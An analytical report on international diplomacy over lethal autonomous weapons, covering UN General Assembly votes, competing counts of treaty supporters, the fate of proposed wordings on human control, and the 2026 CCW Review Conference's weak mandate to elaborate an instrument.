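The General Assembly has voted on an Austrian-led resolution about autonomous weapons every year since 2023, but none has opened treaty negotiations. The first led to a report by the Secretary-General on governments' views. The second provided for consultations in New York, which 96 states attended in May 2025. In the third, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), governments called on the CCW's parties to complete their set of elements "with a view to future negotiation". The campaign was extremely disappointed that the resolution went no further.

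The table gives votes for, votes against and abstentions. The committee totals come from reports by the campaign Stop Killer Robots, including *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023), *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

| Year | Disarmament committee | Full Assembly | Share in favour |
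|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | 93%, then 91% |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | 91%, then 90% |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | 92%, then 93% |
| 2026 | 163 in favour | – | – |

Committee votes in favour fell from 164 in 2023 to 156 in 2025, but eight fewer countries voted and the share in favour hardly changed. In the 2025 plenary, 164 countries voted in favour, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Attendance also accounts for the difference between the committee and plenary votes in 2024. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, a forum post, attributes the five extra votes in that December's plenary to Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada, which had not voted in favour in committee.

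The share of votes in favor stayed stable, but the United States switched from yes to no, which was the most important change. India moved in the other direction, voting against in 2023 and abstaining in 2024. Russia voted against all three resolutions up to 2025.

Britain and the United States both voted for the 2023 resolution while opposing binding rules, so a vote in favour did not necessarily mean support for such rules. The votes are more useful for identifying the governments that object even to a mild text about continuing the discussion.

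### Why the counts of supporters differ

Campaigners and researchers have published very different counts of the governments that support a treaty. Most of these counts are probably accurate for what they measure.

| Number | Date | What a government had to do | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | August 2020 | Call for a ban on the weapons, or on their use | Human Rights Watch |
| 66, then New Zealand | December 2021 | Explicitly call for a new binding instrument | UNA-UK |
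| At least 90 | May 2023 | Express support for a binding instrument | Human Rights Watch |
| 42 | September 2025 | Join a statement backing negotiations on "an instrument" | The sponsors |
| 76 | September 2026 | Back negotiations on the basis of the Group's text | Automated Decision Research |
| 130 | September 2026 | Express general support for a binding instrument at any time since monitoring began | Automated Decision Research |
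| 98 | November 2026 | Support a binding instrument or be open to negotiating one | Stop Killer Robots |

The figure of 76 states comes from *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), published by Automated Decision Research, the campaign's research arm. The September 2025 statement had 42 supporters, and the November working paper had 44, counting the observers Kiribati and Thailand, which were associated with it. Together, the two lists contained 46 different states. Another 26 joined them in March 2026, many through a statement by the African parties to the CCW, and four more came from an updated joint statement, with 47 supporters, in the final session. Of the 76 states, 70 are parties to the CCW, or 55 percent of its 128 members.

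Automated Decision Research noted that some of the 76 governments that backed negotiations on the Group's text had never explicitly supported a legal instrument, so they are not among the 130. The 76 gave their support before governments deleted some of the draft's provisions in the final week. Several of them, including Brazil, Ireland and Cuba, said afterwards that the weaker report was still a sufficient basis for negotiations, but not all the others had repeated their support by the time of the count.

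The 98 falls between the two numbers because the campaign used a different measure from either. Stop Killer Robots' headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, is stronger than the description in JURIST, which reported 98 states "supporting or open to" negotiating one. France is open to a binding result, which is far from Austria's position. The campaign counted at the midpoint of the Review Conference, so the total probably leaves out governments that had backed a treaty years earlier, in New York for example, but were not taking part in Geneva.

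Group statements raise the totals further. Human Rights Watch recorded that the Non-Aligned Movement, which has about 125 members, has called for a binding instrument. But of its members, India opposes one and Singapore thinks one could be premature. Counting every member of a group as a supporter would therefore produce errors, although a statement drafted by a smaller group, such as the African parties, is a better guide to what its members accept.

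Formal submissions avoid that problem but cover fewer countries. The Secretary-General asked for views in 2024, and Stop Killer Robots found clear support for negotiating a binding instrument in 35 of 58 submissions from states and international bodies. It found support for some form of prohibitions and regulations in 47, including 12 that did not clearly ask for binding rules.

Support for a treaty was also lower among the most active delegations than among all countries, two thirds of which wanted one. Automated Decision Research classified the 26 countries that spoke most often in March 2026 and found that 13 supported a binding instrument, 8 did not and 5 had not declared a position. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported that November that a majority of states favoured a binding agreement, but that countries with the technology, including the United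 States and Russia, were reluctant.

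## Which wordings were taken up, and why

Governments have proposed many phrases for limiting autonomous weapons, but most, including the best known, "meaningful human control", never reached an agreed text. "Can be understood", a phrase little known outside the talks, went from the Chair's draft to the final report in less than two days.

### Four levels of uptake

A phrase has the least uptake when one state uses it under the state's own name. It has more when several states put it in a joint working paper, as eleven European governments did in 2025 with the "human element", according to Reaching Critical Will. It has more still when the Chair writes it into a draft for the Group to adopt, and the most when the Group adopts it by consensus.

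The scale measures how far a phrase advanced in the talks, regardless of how many governments favored it. Eighteen delegations used "meaningful human control" at one meeting in 2015, while "human-machine interaction" went from the title of an American paper to a guiding principle in about a year.

Chairs also write summaries of debates, but a phrase does not count as taken up just because it appears in one, since summaries include much that only a few delegations wanted. For example, an annex to the Group's 2018 report includes the statement that concepts such as "meaningful human control" and "human judgment" need more clarification. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) quotes this as the Group's own argument, but the annex appears to be a summary of what delegations said.

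The table gives the earliest sponsor and year that the public record seems to show for twelve phrases.

| Phrase | First sponsor | First year | Highest level | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | United States | 2012 | One state | In the Pentagon's 2023 directive, which is under revision |
| "Meaningful human control" | Article 36 | 2013 | Group paper | Not in the 2026 requirement; the ICRC and campaigners still use it |
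| "Predictable" and "reliable" | France, for predictability | 2014–2015 | Chair's draft | Not in the 2026 report |
| "Human-machine interaction" | United States | 2018 | Consensus | A guiding principle since 2019 |
| "Military objectives by nature", as a limit on targets | ICRC | 2021 | Chair's draft | Not in the drafts since July 2026 |
| "Context-appropriate human involvement" | United Kingdom | 2022 | One state | In British doctrine |
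| "Control", without "human" | Unclear | 2023 | Consensus | Part of the 2026 wording |
| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | The Chair | 2024 | Chair's draft | Lost its adjective in 2026 |
| "Good faith human judgement and care" | United States | 2026 | One state | Not in the 2026 report |
| "Control and human judgement" | The Chair | 2026 | Consensus | The current wording |
| "International law applicable in armed conflict", as the law that control must serve | United States | 2026 | Consensus | The current wording |
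| "Can be understood" | The Chair | 2026 | Consensus | The current wording |

The phrase "control and human judgement" has five features that could each explain why a wording was taken up. It is vague, refers to compliance with existing law, permits weapons that armies already own, was welcomed by a major military power (the United States), and was written by the Chair, who controlled the draft. Because it has all five, its uptake is not evidence of which feature matters most. Phrases with some of these features but not others are better evidence.

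### Vagueness

Vague wording helps diplomats agree because each government can accept it under its own interpretation. "Human-machine interaction", for example, does not specify a person or a task.

"Meaningful" is just as vague, but it failed, probably because it was already associated with one camp. Human Rights Watch told delegates in 2015 that the term mirrored its call for a ban, and the United States objected to it for the same reason. An American diplomat who accepted the phrase would have appeared to accept the campaign's reading of it. "Control" did not have that association once the Group adopted it in 2023 without "human" in front.

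Governments also sometimes preferred precision. According to the United Nations transcript, on 3 September 2026 the Chair used "material" throughout the draft in place of words such as "substantially", which he said were unhelpfully ambiguous. The Group adopted both the wording on control and the much more detailed description of which weapons count as LAWS. Vague wording therefore seems to help mainly where governments disagree about how strict a rule should be.

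### Ties to existing law

The safest wording to propose comes from international humanitarian law (IHL). When the Chair rewrote a paragraph on 3 September to match the CCW's preamble, he pointed out that every party had already agreed to that language. A delegation has to explain itself if it rejects a phrase from a treaty its government has joined.

The ICRC's proposed limit to "military objectives by nature" also uses established legal terms, from Additional Protocol I, but it did not survive. The law lets armies attack other kinds of military objective too, so the proposal would have created a new rule. Established legal wording helps less when a rule would change what armies may do.

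Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with those against blinding lasers and anti-personnel landmines. For each, they examined how campaigners described the problem, whom they mobilised and which forum they chose. They paid particular attention to "grafting", which means attaching a new norm to one that people already accept.

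Campaigners against blinding lasers and landmines could easily tie their demands to existing law. They could argue that blinding a soldier for life violated the ban on unnecessary suffering, and that mines that maimed farmers violated the rule of distinction. Both weapons also caused injuries that were easy to picture. Autonomy, by contrast, is a function that engineers can add to many kinds of weapon, so it leaves no characteristic wound, and a photograph may not show whether a drone has it. Rosert and Sauer also found that autonomous weapons do not necessarily break international humanitarian law, and that meaningful human control is not yet a binding rule of it.

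The legal argument also has a weakness, which Rosert and Sauer had already described in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*. If campaigners object to a weapon because it cannot tell civilians from soldiers, the weapon becomes acceptable once it can. In the comparative study, Rosert and Sauer therefore advised the campaign to emphasise human dignity, ask for a duty to keep human control instead of a ban, and press for majority voting in the CCW.

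The 2026 report supports only part of Rosert and Sauer's advice. Governments agreed on a weak duty of control but removed the reference to ethical considerations, which suggests that an argument from dignity would have done worse in those talks. Rosert and Sauer could answer that the problem was the forum, since they also wanted a different way of voting.

The study's method is also limited because both campaigns used for comparison ended in a ban. It can show how the campaign against autonomous weapons differs from them, but without a failed campaign to compare, it is hard to know which differences matter.

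### The backing of a major power

American support helped some phrases gain acceptance. The United States asked for "international law applicable in armed conflict" on 1 September 2026, and the phrase appeared in the Chair's account of the final text. But no other country took up the full phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and many delegations rejected "good faith human judgement and care" in March 2026. Few states have adopted China's division of autonomous weapons into "acceptable" and "unacceptable" ones.

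The United States was more effective at opposing wordings than at promoting them. It objected openly to "meaningful human control" and to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and, according to the *Washington Post*'s anonymous sources, worked with Russia to remove "predictable" and "reliable". None of these wordings reached consensus, whereas two of the four phrases in the table that the United States sponsored did. A major power seems to be much better at keeping words out than at getting them in, as one would expect under consensus, although in principle any of the 128 parties could block wording.

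The removal of "predictable" shows that a government may reject wording in an international text even when it matches the government's own policy. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) examined the Pentagon's 2012 directive and concluded that designing a weapon for human control means ensuring a significant level of reliability and predictability. The Americans therefore probably objected less to making weapons predictable than to wording that might make this seem legally required.

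### Low cost to weapons already in service

According to Rosert and Sauer, Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argued in 2018 that written law will always lag behind weapons, and that scholars should also look at the norms that emerge as armies develop and use those weapons. On this view, a navy that runs a defensive gun in automatic mode for decades without protest helps establish a norm that a person need not approve each shot.

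In the debate of 1 September 2026, Czechia and the United States both used existing weapons to judge whether a rule was reasonable. Czechia cited missile defences, and the United States cited decades of automated controls. As far as the record shows, the adopted text forbids none of those weapons.

Governments may have given up "predictable" and "reliable" more to protect the weapons they hope to build than the ones they own. Armies already test their weapons for reliability, so the burden on existing weapons does not explain the decision. In March 2026 Belgium told the Group that its military commanders, who would answer for mistakes, wanted systems with "predictable and controllable effects", according to the United Nations (2026) transcript. But the terms would have been harder to satisfy for weapons that learn, as Türkiye objected.

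The burden on states also does not explain why the paragraph on manufacture was removed. The paragraph covered only weapons that nobody could use lawfully, and no government says it has any.

### The Chair's control of the draft

The Chair, In den Bosch, had more influence on the wording than any single delegation. Four of the twelve phrases in the table first appear in his drafts or suggestions, counting "control and human judgement" separately from its parts.

 

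He coined three of them and took the fourth, "international law applicable in armed conflict", from the CCW's preamble after the United States asked for such a reference.

He also decided what delegates discussed and when. In March 2026 he told them that he had "only one more chance to come up with a total revision", because the last session would be only five days long. On 3 September he asked them not to change the description of LAWS and moved the paragraphs on human control to an informal meeting. He removed the paragraph on manufacture himself. "Can be understood" was his own amendment, and it remained in the text after the final night.

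He did not control all of the wording. He had to drop "context-appropriate" after two years of including it in his drafts, and he could not keep "predictable" and "reliable", which he was still defending the day before the report was due.

In March, Pakistan's delegate had warned the Chair about the last night of talks, recalling that in 2023 the Group sat until one or two in the morning, asked delegations whether they could live with each passage, and "ended up deleting almost everything". Belgium feared that similar deletions would follow. According to the United Nations transcript, the Chair told delegates on Friday 4 September to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device for running past a deadline without changing the official date. Human Rights Watch reported that the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. Most of the text survived this time, but a deadline favours delegations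 that are willing to leave without an agreement, because the others have more to lose.

### Counting the words

Only one published study seems to have coded the Group's documents systematically. Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2020), in *Meaningful Human Control of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, took 43 documents connected with the two sessions of 2018 and marked every passage that matched one of their categories. They found 1,176 passages about the relationship between people and machines, of which roughly 251 (21 percent) referred to control in general and only about 38 (3 percent) to "meaningful human control" by name. The states that used the full phrase were mainly supporters of a ban, such as Pakistan and Brazil.

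Riebe and colleagues also counted the qualities that speakers wanted in the technology. Predictability came up in 74 passages and reliability in 70; only questions of time came up more often, in 77. Predictability appeared in the 2018 documents about twice as often as meaningful human control, but neither term reached the 2026 report, so frequent use evidently does not secure adoption. However, the plain noun "control" was already far more common than "meaningful human control", which is consistent with what the Group adopted later.

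The sample is too uneven to support much more. Riebe and colleagues chose country statements partly to reflect which governments dominated the debate, and left out some speakers. Only about half of the 43 documents are government working papers or statements. The rest include two lists of participants, a Samsung press release and an interview with the founder of the robot maker Boston Dynamics. Six documents came from the American government, which avoided the campaign's phrase, so the 3 percent may be too low for the Group as a whole.

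A full study would need every statement, working paper and draft from 2014 to 2026. One model is *Understanding State Preferences With Text As Data* (Baturo, Dasandi and Mikhaylov, 2017), which used software to estimate governments' positions from more than 7,300 speeches given in the UN's annual General Debate between 1970 and 2014. Those speeches are unusually regular, because most countries give one a year on the same occasion. The Group's documents are less regular, and few come from states. UNODA lists five numbered working papers for 2026, and Türkiye submitted the only one from a party to the treaty. The others came from Egypt, the Chair, the ICRC and a civil society group.

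Researchers would therefore have to use the transcripts and correct them first. In the United Nations transcript of the Chair presenting the report to the preparatory meeting, speech-recognition software turned "control and human judgement" into "controlling human judgment", so a search for the agreed phrase would miss the Chair's announcement of it.

The researchers would also have to distinguish using a phrase from quoting it to reject it. Otherwise, the United States would count as a frequent user of "meaningful human control". Two people should code each passage independently and report how often they agree. Long documents should not outweigh short ones, and a joint statement should count once as a text and separately for each sponsor. The researchers would need to record failed phrases as well as successful ones, and choose their explanations before looking at the results. The table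 above does not meet that standard, because it lists selected phrases whose outcomes were already known.

### Agreeing on words and agreeing on meaning

*Meaningful Human Control* (2022) attributes the stalling of the talks to numerous debates over terminology, and notes the lack of consensus on whether "meaningful human control" adds anything to negotiations on regulation. These debates can be only part of the explanation, because governments settled on wording in September 2026 and still did not agree in November to negotiate a treaty, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

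Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar, questioned whether armies could put meaningful human control into practice. According to Riebe and colleagues, she thought "distributed control" more practical. In an air strike, for example, intelligence analysts find the target, planners choose the weapon, lawyers check the plan and a pilot releases the bomb. Nobody in that chain controls everything, so it is more useful to ask which person decides what, and with what information, than whether "the human" has enough control. A government could answer that question without choosing an adjective, such as "meaningful", to describe control.

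New phrases do not resolve governments' disagreement about how much autonomy to restrict. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes replacing "control" with "command", partly because it seems paradoxical to field autonomous systems and then restrict them to satisfy a requirement of control. Governments would presumably argue about "command" in the same way.

The Group's methods made it easier to agree on words alone, and Belgium and Britain both accepted that the report could come before a shared understanding. In March 2026 Belgium suggested drafting the report so that delegations would not have to "actively or positively endorse every word". On 3 September Britain said the text would lead to discussions elsewhere, among lawyers and technical experts, about the principles in it.

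What governments put on record at the time sometimes shows whether they agreed on a text's meaning or only on its words. Türkiye and Austria joined the same consensus but agreed only on the words, since Türkiye called the text a "technical reference" and denied that it created any new standard, while Austria wanted one. By contrast, the Chair put on record an explanation of "specific group of targets", with an example, and nobody disputed it. This was probably the closest the Group came to agreeing on meaning.

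A better test is to give several governments the same case and compare their answers. During the last session, the UN research institute UNIDIR held four workshops using scenarios of how armies might use LAWS and questions about the applicable law. If governments published their answers to a case like the radar munition over the village, readers could see whether each one takes "control" to require a link for calling the weapon back. Governments that gave the same answer would agree on the meaning, even if their reasons differed.

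Where governments will not answer, their national rules are the next best evidence. Anyone can check whether a defence ministry changes its rules on search areas, time limits or testing after accepting the 2026 text. If neither Türkiye nor Austria changed its rules, their rules may already have met the standard, or neither government may have thought the text set one, so a reader would have to compare the two countries' rules.

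## Why there is no binding agreement

Governments came closest to negotiating binding rules at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. A clear majority wanted a mandate to negotiate a new protocol, but they accepted a mandate to write an instrument and left its legal force to be decided later.

### The plans on the table

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed the fastest timetable. Under their proposal, the expert group would negotiate a protocol over 25 days in 2027 and submit a draft to that year's annual meeting (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). They named no particular prohibitions and proposed to build on the elements agreed in September.

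On 23 October Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair one of the conference's main committees, circulated a rival timetable. He also proposed a protocol, but allowed two years to negotiate it, with 15 days of talks each year. Early in conference week a clear majority backed his plan, while about a dozen states preferred the one-year deadline.

The United States argued on 4 November for a non-binding document, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the conference papers. The American delegation said governments could update such a document as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it at once without waiting for ratification.

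| Plan | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | Draft protocol | Annual meeting of 2027 | 25 in one year |
| Schialer | Draft protocol | Annual meeting of 2028 | 30 over two years |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 30 over three years |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided legal nature | Report to the annual meeting of 2028 | 20 over two years |

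The United States was partly right that its document would be quicker than a protocol. Protocol V took three years to enter into force after adoption, so a protocol adopted in late 2027 might have bound its first members in late 2030, about a year after the first version of the American document. But that document would not have been binding, and the United States wanted a five-year mandate that ran until the next Review Conference in 2031.

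### The dispute over observers

The conference nearly failed to discuss any of these plans. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that the annual meetings on two existing protocols, on 12 and 13 November, ended without adopting their agendas. Russia would agree to the agendas only if observer organisations spoke in a single slot at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". If any party complained that an observer had broken this condition, the whole slot would have to stop.

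Russia's target was the European Union, an observer since the first Review Conference in 1995, which often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. But the rule would have affected every observer in the same speaking slot. If an EU diplomat mentioned Ukraine and Russia complained, the Red Cross delegate waiting to speak next would also have lost their turn. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say. The United States also objected to the rule, so it was not simply following Russia on procedure.

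On the Monday, Russia blocked the agenda of the Review Conference, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and they failed to agree on the opening part of a final declaration. They also could not formally review how the Convention was working, which is the purpose of a Review Conference. According to the Japanese report, the final document does not name the objectors or give their reasons.

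The dispute took up time and helped move the talks off camera, but it did not decide the outcome. Delegations were discussing autonomous weapons by Tuesday, when Pakistan called the mandate the decision that "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention". They still had three days and a night left, which they used to weaken the text.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The table below relies on one account of the closed meetings for the intermediate drafts, by Løvold of the pro-treaty group Lex International. The final wording is better supported, since press reports and the Japanese summary of the adopted document agree with it.

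| Time | Verb | Product | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 October (Schialer) | "Negotiate" | "Protocol" | – |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate", or "consider and formulate" | "Protocol", or "instrument or instruments" | "Clarify" or "codify" the law; new rules only "where necessary" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | "Framework protocol" | "Specify" and "codify" the law; further rules "where appropriate" |
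| Friday night | Negotiate | A "protocol", then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" | – |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | "Instrument" | "Including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" | "Instrument" | No mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The alternative wording that appeared on Thursday, "consider and formulate", closely matched the Group's 2023 mandate. Automated Decision Research quotes that mandate, which told the Group to "further consider and formulate" a set of elements. The proposed wording would have given the Group the same task again, two months after it had finished.

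According to Løvold, nobody seemed to know how Friday's "framework protocol" would fit as a second framework under the CCW. It was probably an attempt to give one side the word "protocol" and the other a text with little in it.

Supporters of a treaty made their largest concession before Russia's last objection. By two in the morning the text no longer promised a protocol, which left open whether any agreement would be binding. Russia still refused the word "negotiate" and reportedly also the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation is said to have insisted that he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. The conference ended just before five, according to a *Guardian* report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

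Accounts differ on who blocked the treaty. The *Guardian* attributed the collapse to Russian objections, Løvold blamed both Russia and the United States, and Swiss press coverage named the United States among the opponents. The American working paper clearly shows that Washington opposed a protocol, but in Løvold's account of the last hours, only Russia rejected specific wording. It is unknown whether the United States would have blocked the two o'clock text on its own. Consensus makes this hard to find out, because once one government has objected, the others can stay silent.

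### What the Group may do in 2027 and 2028

Under the new mandate, the Group is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to 日本時事新聞, the final document adds the familiar condition that the parties are not prejudging the instrument's nature. The instrument is to set out the principles and requirements of international humanitarian law that apply to lethal autonomous weapons systems, and ways of implementing them. The Group will consider how existing law applies, which measures would help states follow it, and whether the law needs to be codified or developed. It must also recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

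The first sessions are due on 1–5 March and 30 August–3 September 2027. The Chair will brief the annual meeting that November, and the Group will report to the annual meeting of 2028. The parties also formally endorsed the September elements and agreed to add one full-time post to the small office that supports the Convention.

The verb in the 2026 mandate matters less than the headlines suggested. In 2019, on Russia's proposal, the General Assembly set up a committee "to elaborate a comprehensive international convention" on cybercrime, and its work became a treaty five years later. An "instrument" can also be binding. In 2002 the CCW's parties agreed to negotiate "an instrument" on explosive remnants of war, which became Protocol V. The 2026 mandate is weak because neither its verb nor the word "instrument" commits anyone to binding rules, and the Group needs consensus even to recommend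 them.

The Swiss foreign ministry nevertheless called the result "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament", in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). A Swiss ambassador, Julien Thöni, had presided over the conference, so the ministry had reason to present it as a success. The ministry also argued, Jurist reports, that consensus had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a "significant achievement" but also of a glass half full or half empty. Beatrice Fihn, who founded Lex International, said the parties were "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

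The Group's mandates give the Swiss view some support, since they have moved from "possible measures" to elements of an instrument and now to the instrument itself.

The schedule supports the critics. The Group had about 30 meeting days over three years to produce the elements, and it lost several of the strongest in the final week. It now has 20 days to turn the remaining elements into a complete instrument and settle whether it should be legally binding, a question governments have failed to resolve since 2014.

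### Earlier stalls

The expert group had already failed once to agree on conclusions before a Review Conference. In 2021, according to SIPRI, Russia and a few other delegations, particularly India and Cuba, opposed most of the draft report. The Belgian chair, Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, had to issue it as a summary under his own responsibility. Cuba had backed a ban since 2014, so its reasons presumably differed from Russia's. Some governments may reject a consensus text because it is too weak, while others reject the same text because it is too strong.

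The Sixth Review Conference that December therefore had little to work with beyond a proposal for a new mandate. Human Rights Watch recorded that ten states, including Argentina, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, wanted a protocol banning fully autonomous weapons, autonomous weapons aimed at people, and systems "lacking sufficient predictability, foreseeability, reliability, oversight, or explainability". But the conference gave the Group only the mandate on "possible measures".

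That mandate became an agenda item for 2022. When the Group met in March, less than two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia held up the adoption of the agenda, complaining that closed airspace kept its experts from travelling to Geneva. Delegates did part of their work informally, and the Group completed its thin consensus report in July.

During the same session, ten states, including Nigeria and Kazakhstan, submitted the *Roadmap Towards a New Protocol on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). They did so under an agenda item that covered "elaboration, by consensus, of possible measures" and mentioned the existing protocols as examples. The Group could have drafted a protocol under that wording if every state had wanted one. Supporters of a treaty have now accepted the verb "elaborate" again, still subject to consensus.

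Varella (2025), in *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, timed that year's annual meeting at 31 minutes. By then, repeated blocking had made some posts hard to fill. The Eastern European Group gave up its right to nominate the next Review Conference's president. The right passed to the Non-Aligned Movement, and the task eventually fell to Thöni. Varella was not surprised by the reluctance, since states had refused to confirm the rules or had insisted on working informally at earlier meetings.

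These stalls had different causes. In 2021 the parties disagreed about the substance of a text, while the disputes of March 2022 and November 2026 were mostly about Russia's war and its treatment in Geneva. Procedural blocking is an easy way to use up days that supporters of a treaty need, but it does not explain well why there is no treaty, because the parties still produced a mandate or a report each time.

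### Four explanations and some older treaties

Campaigners usually blame the consensus practice. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, argues that consensus has shifted "from an aspiration to a requirement" and rewards governments that are willing to withhold agreement. In late October, 163 countries in the General Assembly's disarmament committee asked the CCW to advance to negotiations. Only Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and nine countries, including China, abstained. Three weeks later in Geneva, a far smaller number of governments could block that move.

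The consensus rule is one explanation for the CCW's failure to agree on binding rules for autonomous weapons, but the CCW has adopted binding rules by consensus before. Three other explanations are that states which have such weapons or plan to build them do not want to be restricted, that governments sincerely disagree about what existing law requires, and that nobody has defined the terms well enough to write rules with them. Earlier negotiations on other weapons provide a rough test of all four.

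| Case | How states decided | Governments with most to lose | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | CCW consensus | Few; the United States had just changed its policy | Narrow | Binding ban |
| Anti-personnel mines, 1996 | CCW consensus | Many armies with large stocks | Agreed in the talks | Stricter limits, no ban |
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Outside the CCW, with voting allowed | Stayed out | Agreed in the talks | Binding ban |
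| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Outside the CCW, with voting allowed | Stayed out | Disputed until the final negotiations | Binding ban with exemptions |
| Cluster munitions, 2011 | CCW consensus | Backed a weak protocol | Agreed outside the CCW in 2008 | No protocol |
| Autonomous weapons, 2026 | CCW consensus | Several, including Russia and the United States | Working description agreed | Mandate to draft |

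Lasers and mines are unusually easy to compare because the same Review Conference dealt with both. It adopted the laser protocol in Vienna in October 1995 and the stricter mine rules in Geneva the following May. Largely the same delegations decided both by consensus, so consensus cannot explain why they banned one weapon and only restricted the other.

Military interest explains the difference between mines and blinding lasers much better. Armies held tens of millions of anti-personnel mines and relied on them to protect borders and positions, but almost none relied on blinding lasers. Weeks before the Vienna meeting, the US defense secretary had renounced lasers designed to blind people permanently. The protocol also still allowed useful lasers, since it covers only weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness and exempts blinding that is a side effect of other legitimate uses,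 such as marking a target.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have no such change of policy to build on. The closest equivalent would be the United States accepting a ban on weapons whose effects nobody can foresee, which it resisted in September.

Owning autonomous weapons does not by itself determine a government's position, though. France, Germany and Sweden all make sensor-fused munitions that choose their own targets, and all three joined the 42 states that wanted negotiations. North Korea is hardly a leader in the field but voted against the resolution. Russia and Israel have been fighting wars in which they expect autonomy to help, and the United States wants to keep its options open for a war with a strong opponent. France and Germany would probably give up little under a treaty like the two-tier draft.

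The 2011 case also shows that states other than the great powers can use consensus to block an agreement. The United States, with support from Russia, China and India among others, wanted a CCW protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and permitted many newer ones. About fifty states, including Austria, Mexico and Norway, refused because a weaker second treaty might have legitimised weapons that the 2008 treaty banned. Supporters of a strong treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same in 2028 if the Group produced a permissive text.

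In November 2026, states could have rejected any mandate aimed at less than a protocol, as Stop Killer Robots had urged, but no party blocked the weak one. A refusal would have left the Group with no mandate, and Belgium had warned a month earlier that failure to agree on a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the CCW. Governments such as France and Germany, which wanted negotiations but also wanted the military powers to take part, had particular reason to keep the process going.

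Whether governments sincerely disagree about the law is harder to judge, because a government that wants freedom of action will tend to find the law sufficient. But the disagreement is at least partly real. In May 2025, according to Varella, Austria defended human control by citing Article 57(2) of Additional Protocol I, on precautions in attack. The United States has never joined that treaty, so the two governments were arguing from different legal obligations.

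The drafts of 19 and 20 November gave opponents most of what their legal argument called for. The instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and develop new rules only where needed. A government worried only that diplomats would invent obligations could have accepted those terms, disputed each paragraph, and still vetoed the final text. Russia refused to begin negotiations. Its delegates might answer that codifying a rule also fixes its interpretation, which is true, and that phrases like "where appropriate" tend to be read more broadly over time. But these are objections to being bound more than arguments about what the law says.

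The laser precedent also suggests that states can disagree about existing law and still agree on a new rule when they give up little by accepting it. In 1988, US Army lawyers concluded that using lasers against soldiers was lawful. Seven years later, the United States joined the consensus on a ban without having to concede that the weapon had already been illegal.

The lack of agreed definitions seems to be the weakest of the four explanations. The Group agreed on a detailed description of LAWS in September 2026, and this made no visible difference in November. Governments that wanted a ban on cluster munitions began their talks in 2007 without an agreed definition and settled one during the negotiations. It exempts munitions with fewer than ten submunitions if each weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and has electronic means of destroying and deactivating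 itself. The German SMArt 155 shell, which Article 36 had used to illustrate the problem of human control, qualifies for the exemption. So negotiators had dealt with a borderline case of this problem before the talks on autonomous weapons began.

Vague terms make it harder to agree on content, but governments normally settle definitions during negotiations. A government that asks for definitions first can therefore postpone negotiations indefinitely.

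The best account therefore combines two of the explanations. A few military powers see little to gain from binding rules, and the practice of deciding by consensus lets them block an agreement for everyone. Without that practice there would probably be a treaty by now, but those powers would not be in it. If they were willing to accept binding rules, the parties could work within the consensus practice, as they did in 1995. Six cases cannot prove this, and the political climate was also more favorable to arms control in the 1990s than it has been since 2022.

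### A majority vote inside the CCW

The Convention contains a way around the first veto. Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed out in an August briefing that once a state proposes a protocol under Article 8, the UN Secretary-General asks all parties for their views and must convene a negotiating conference open to every state if a majority agrees. With 128 parties, a majority is 65.

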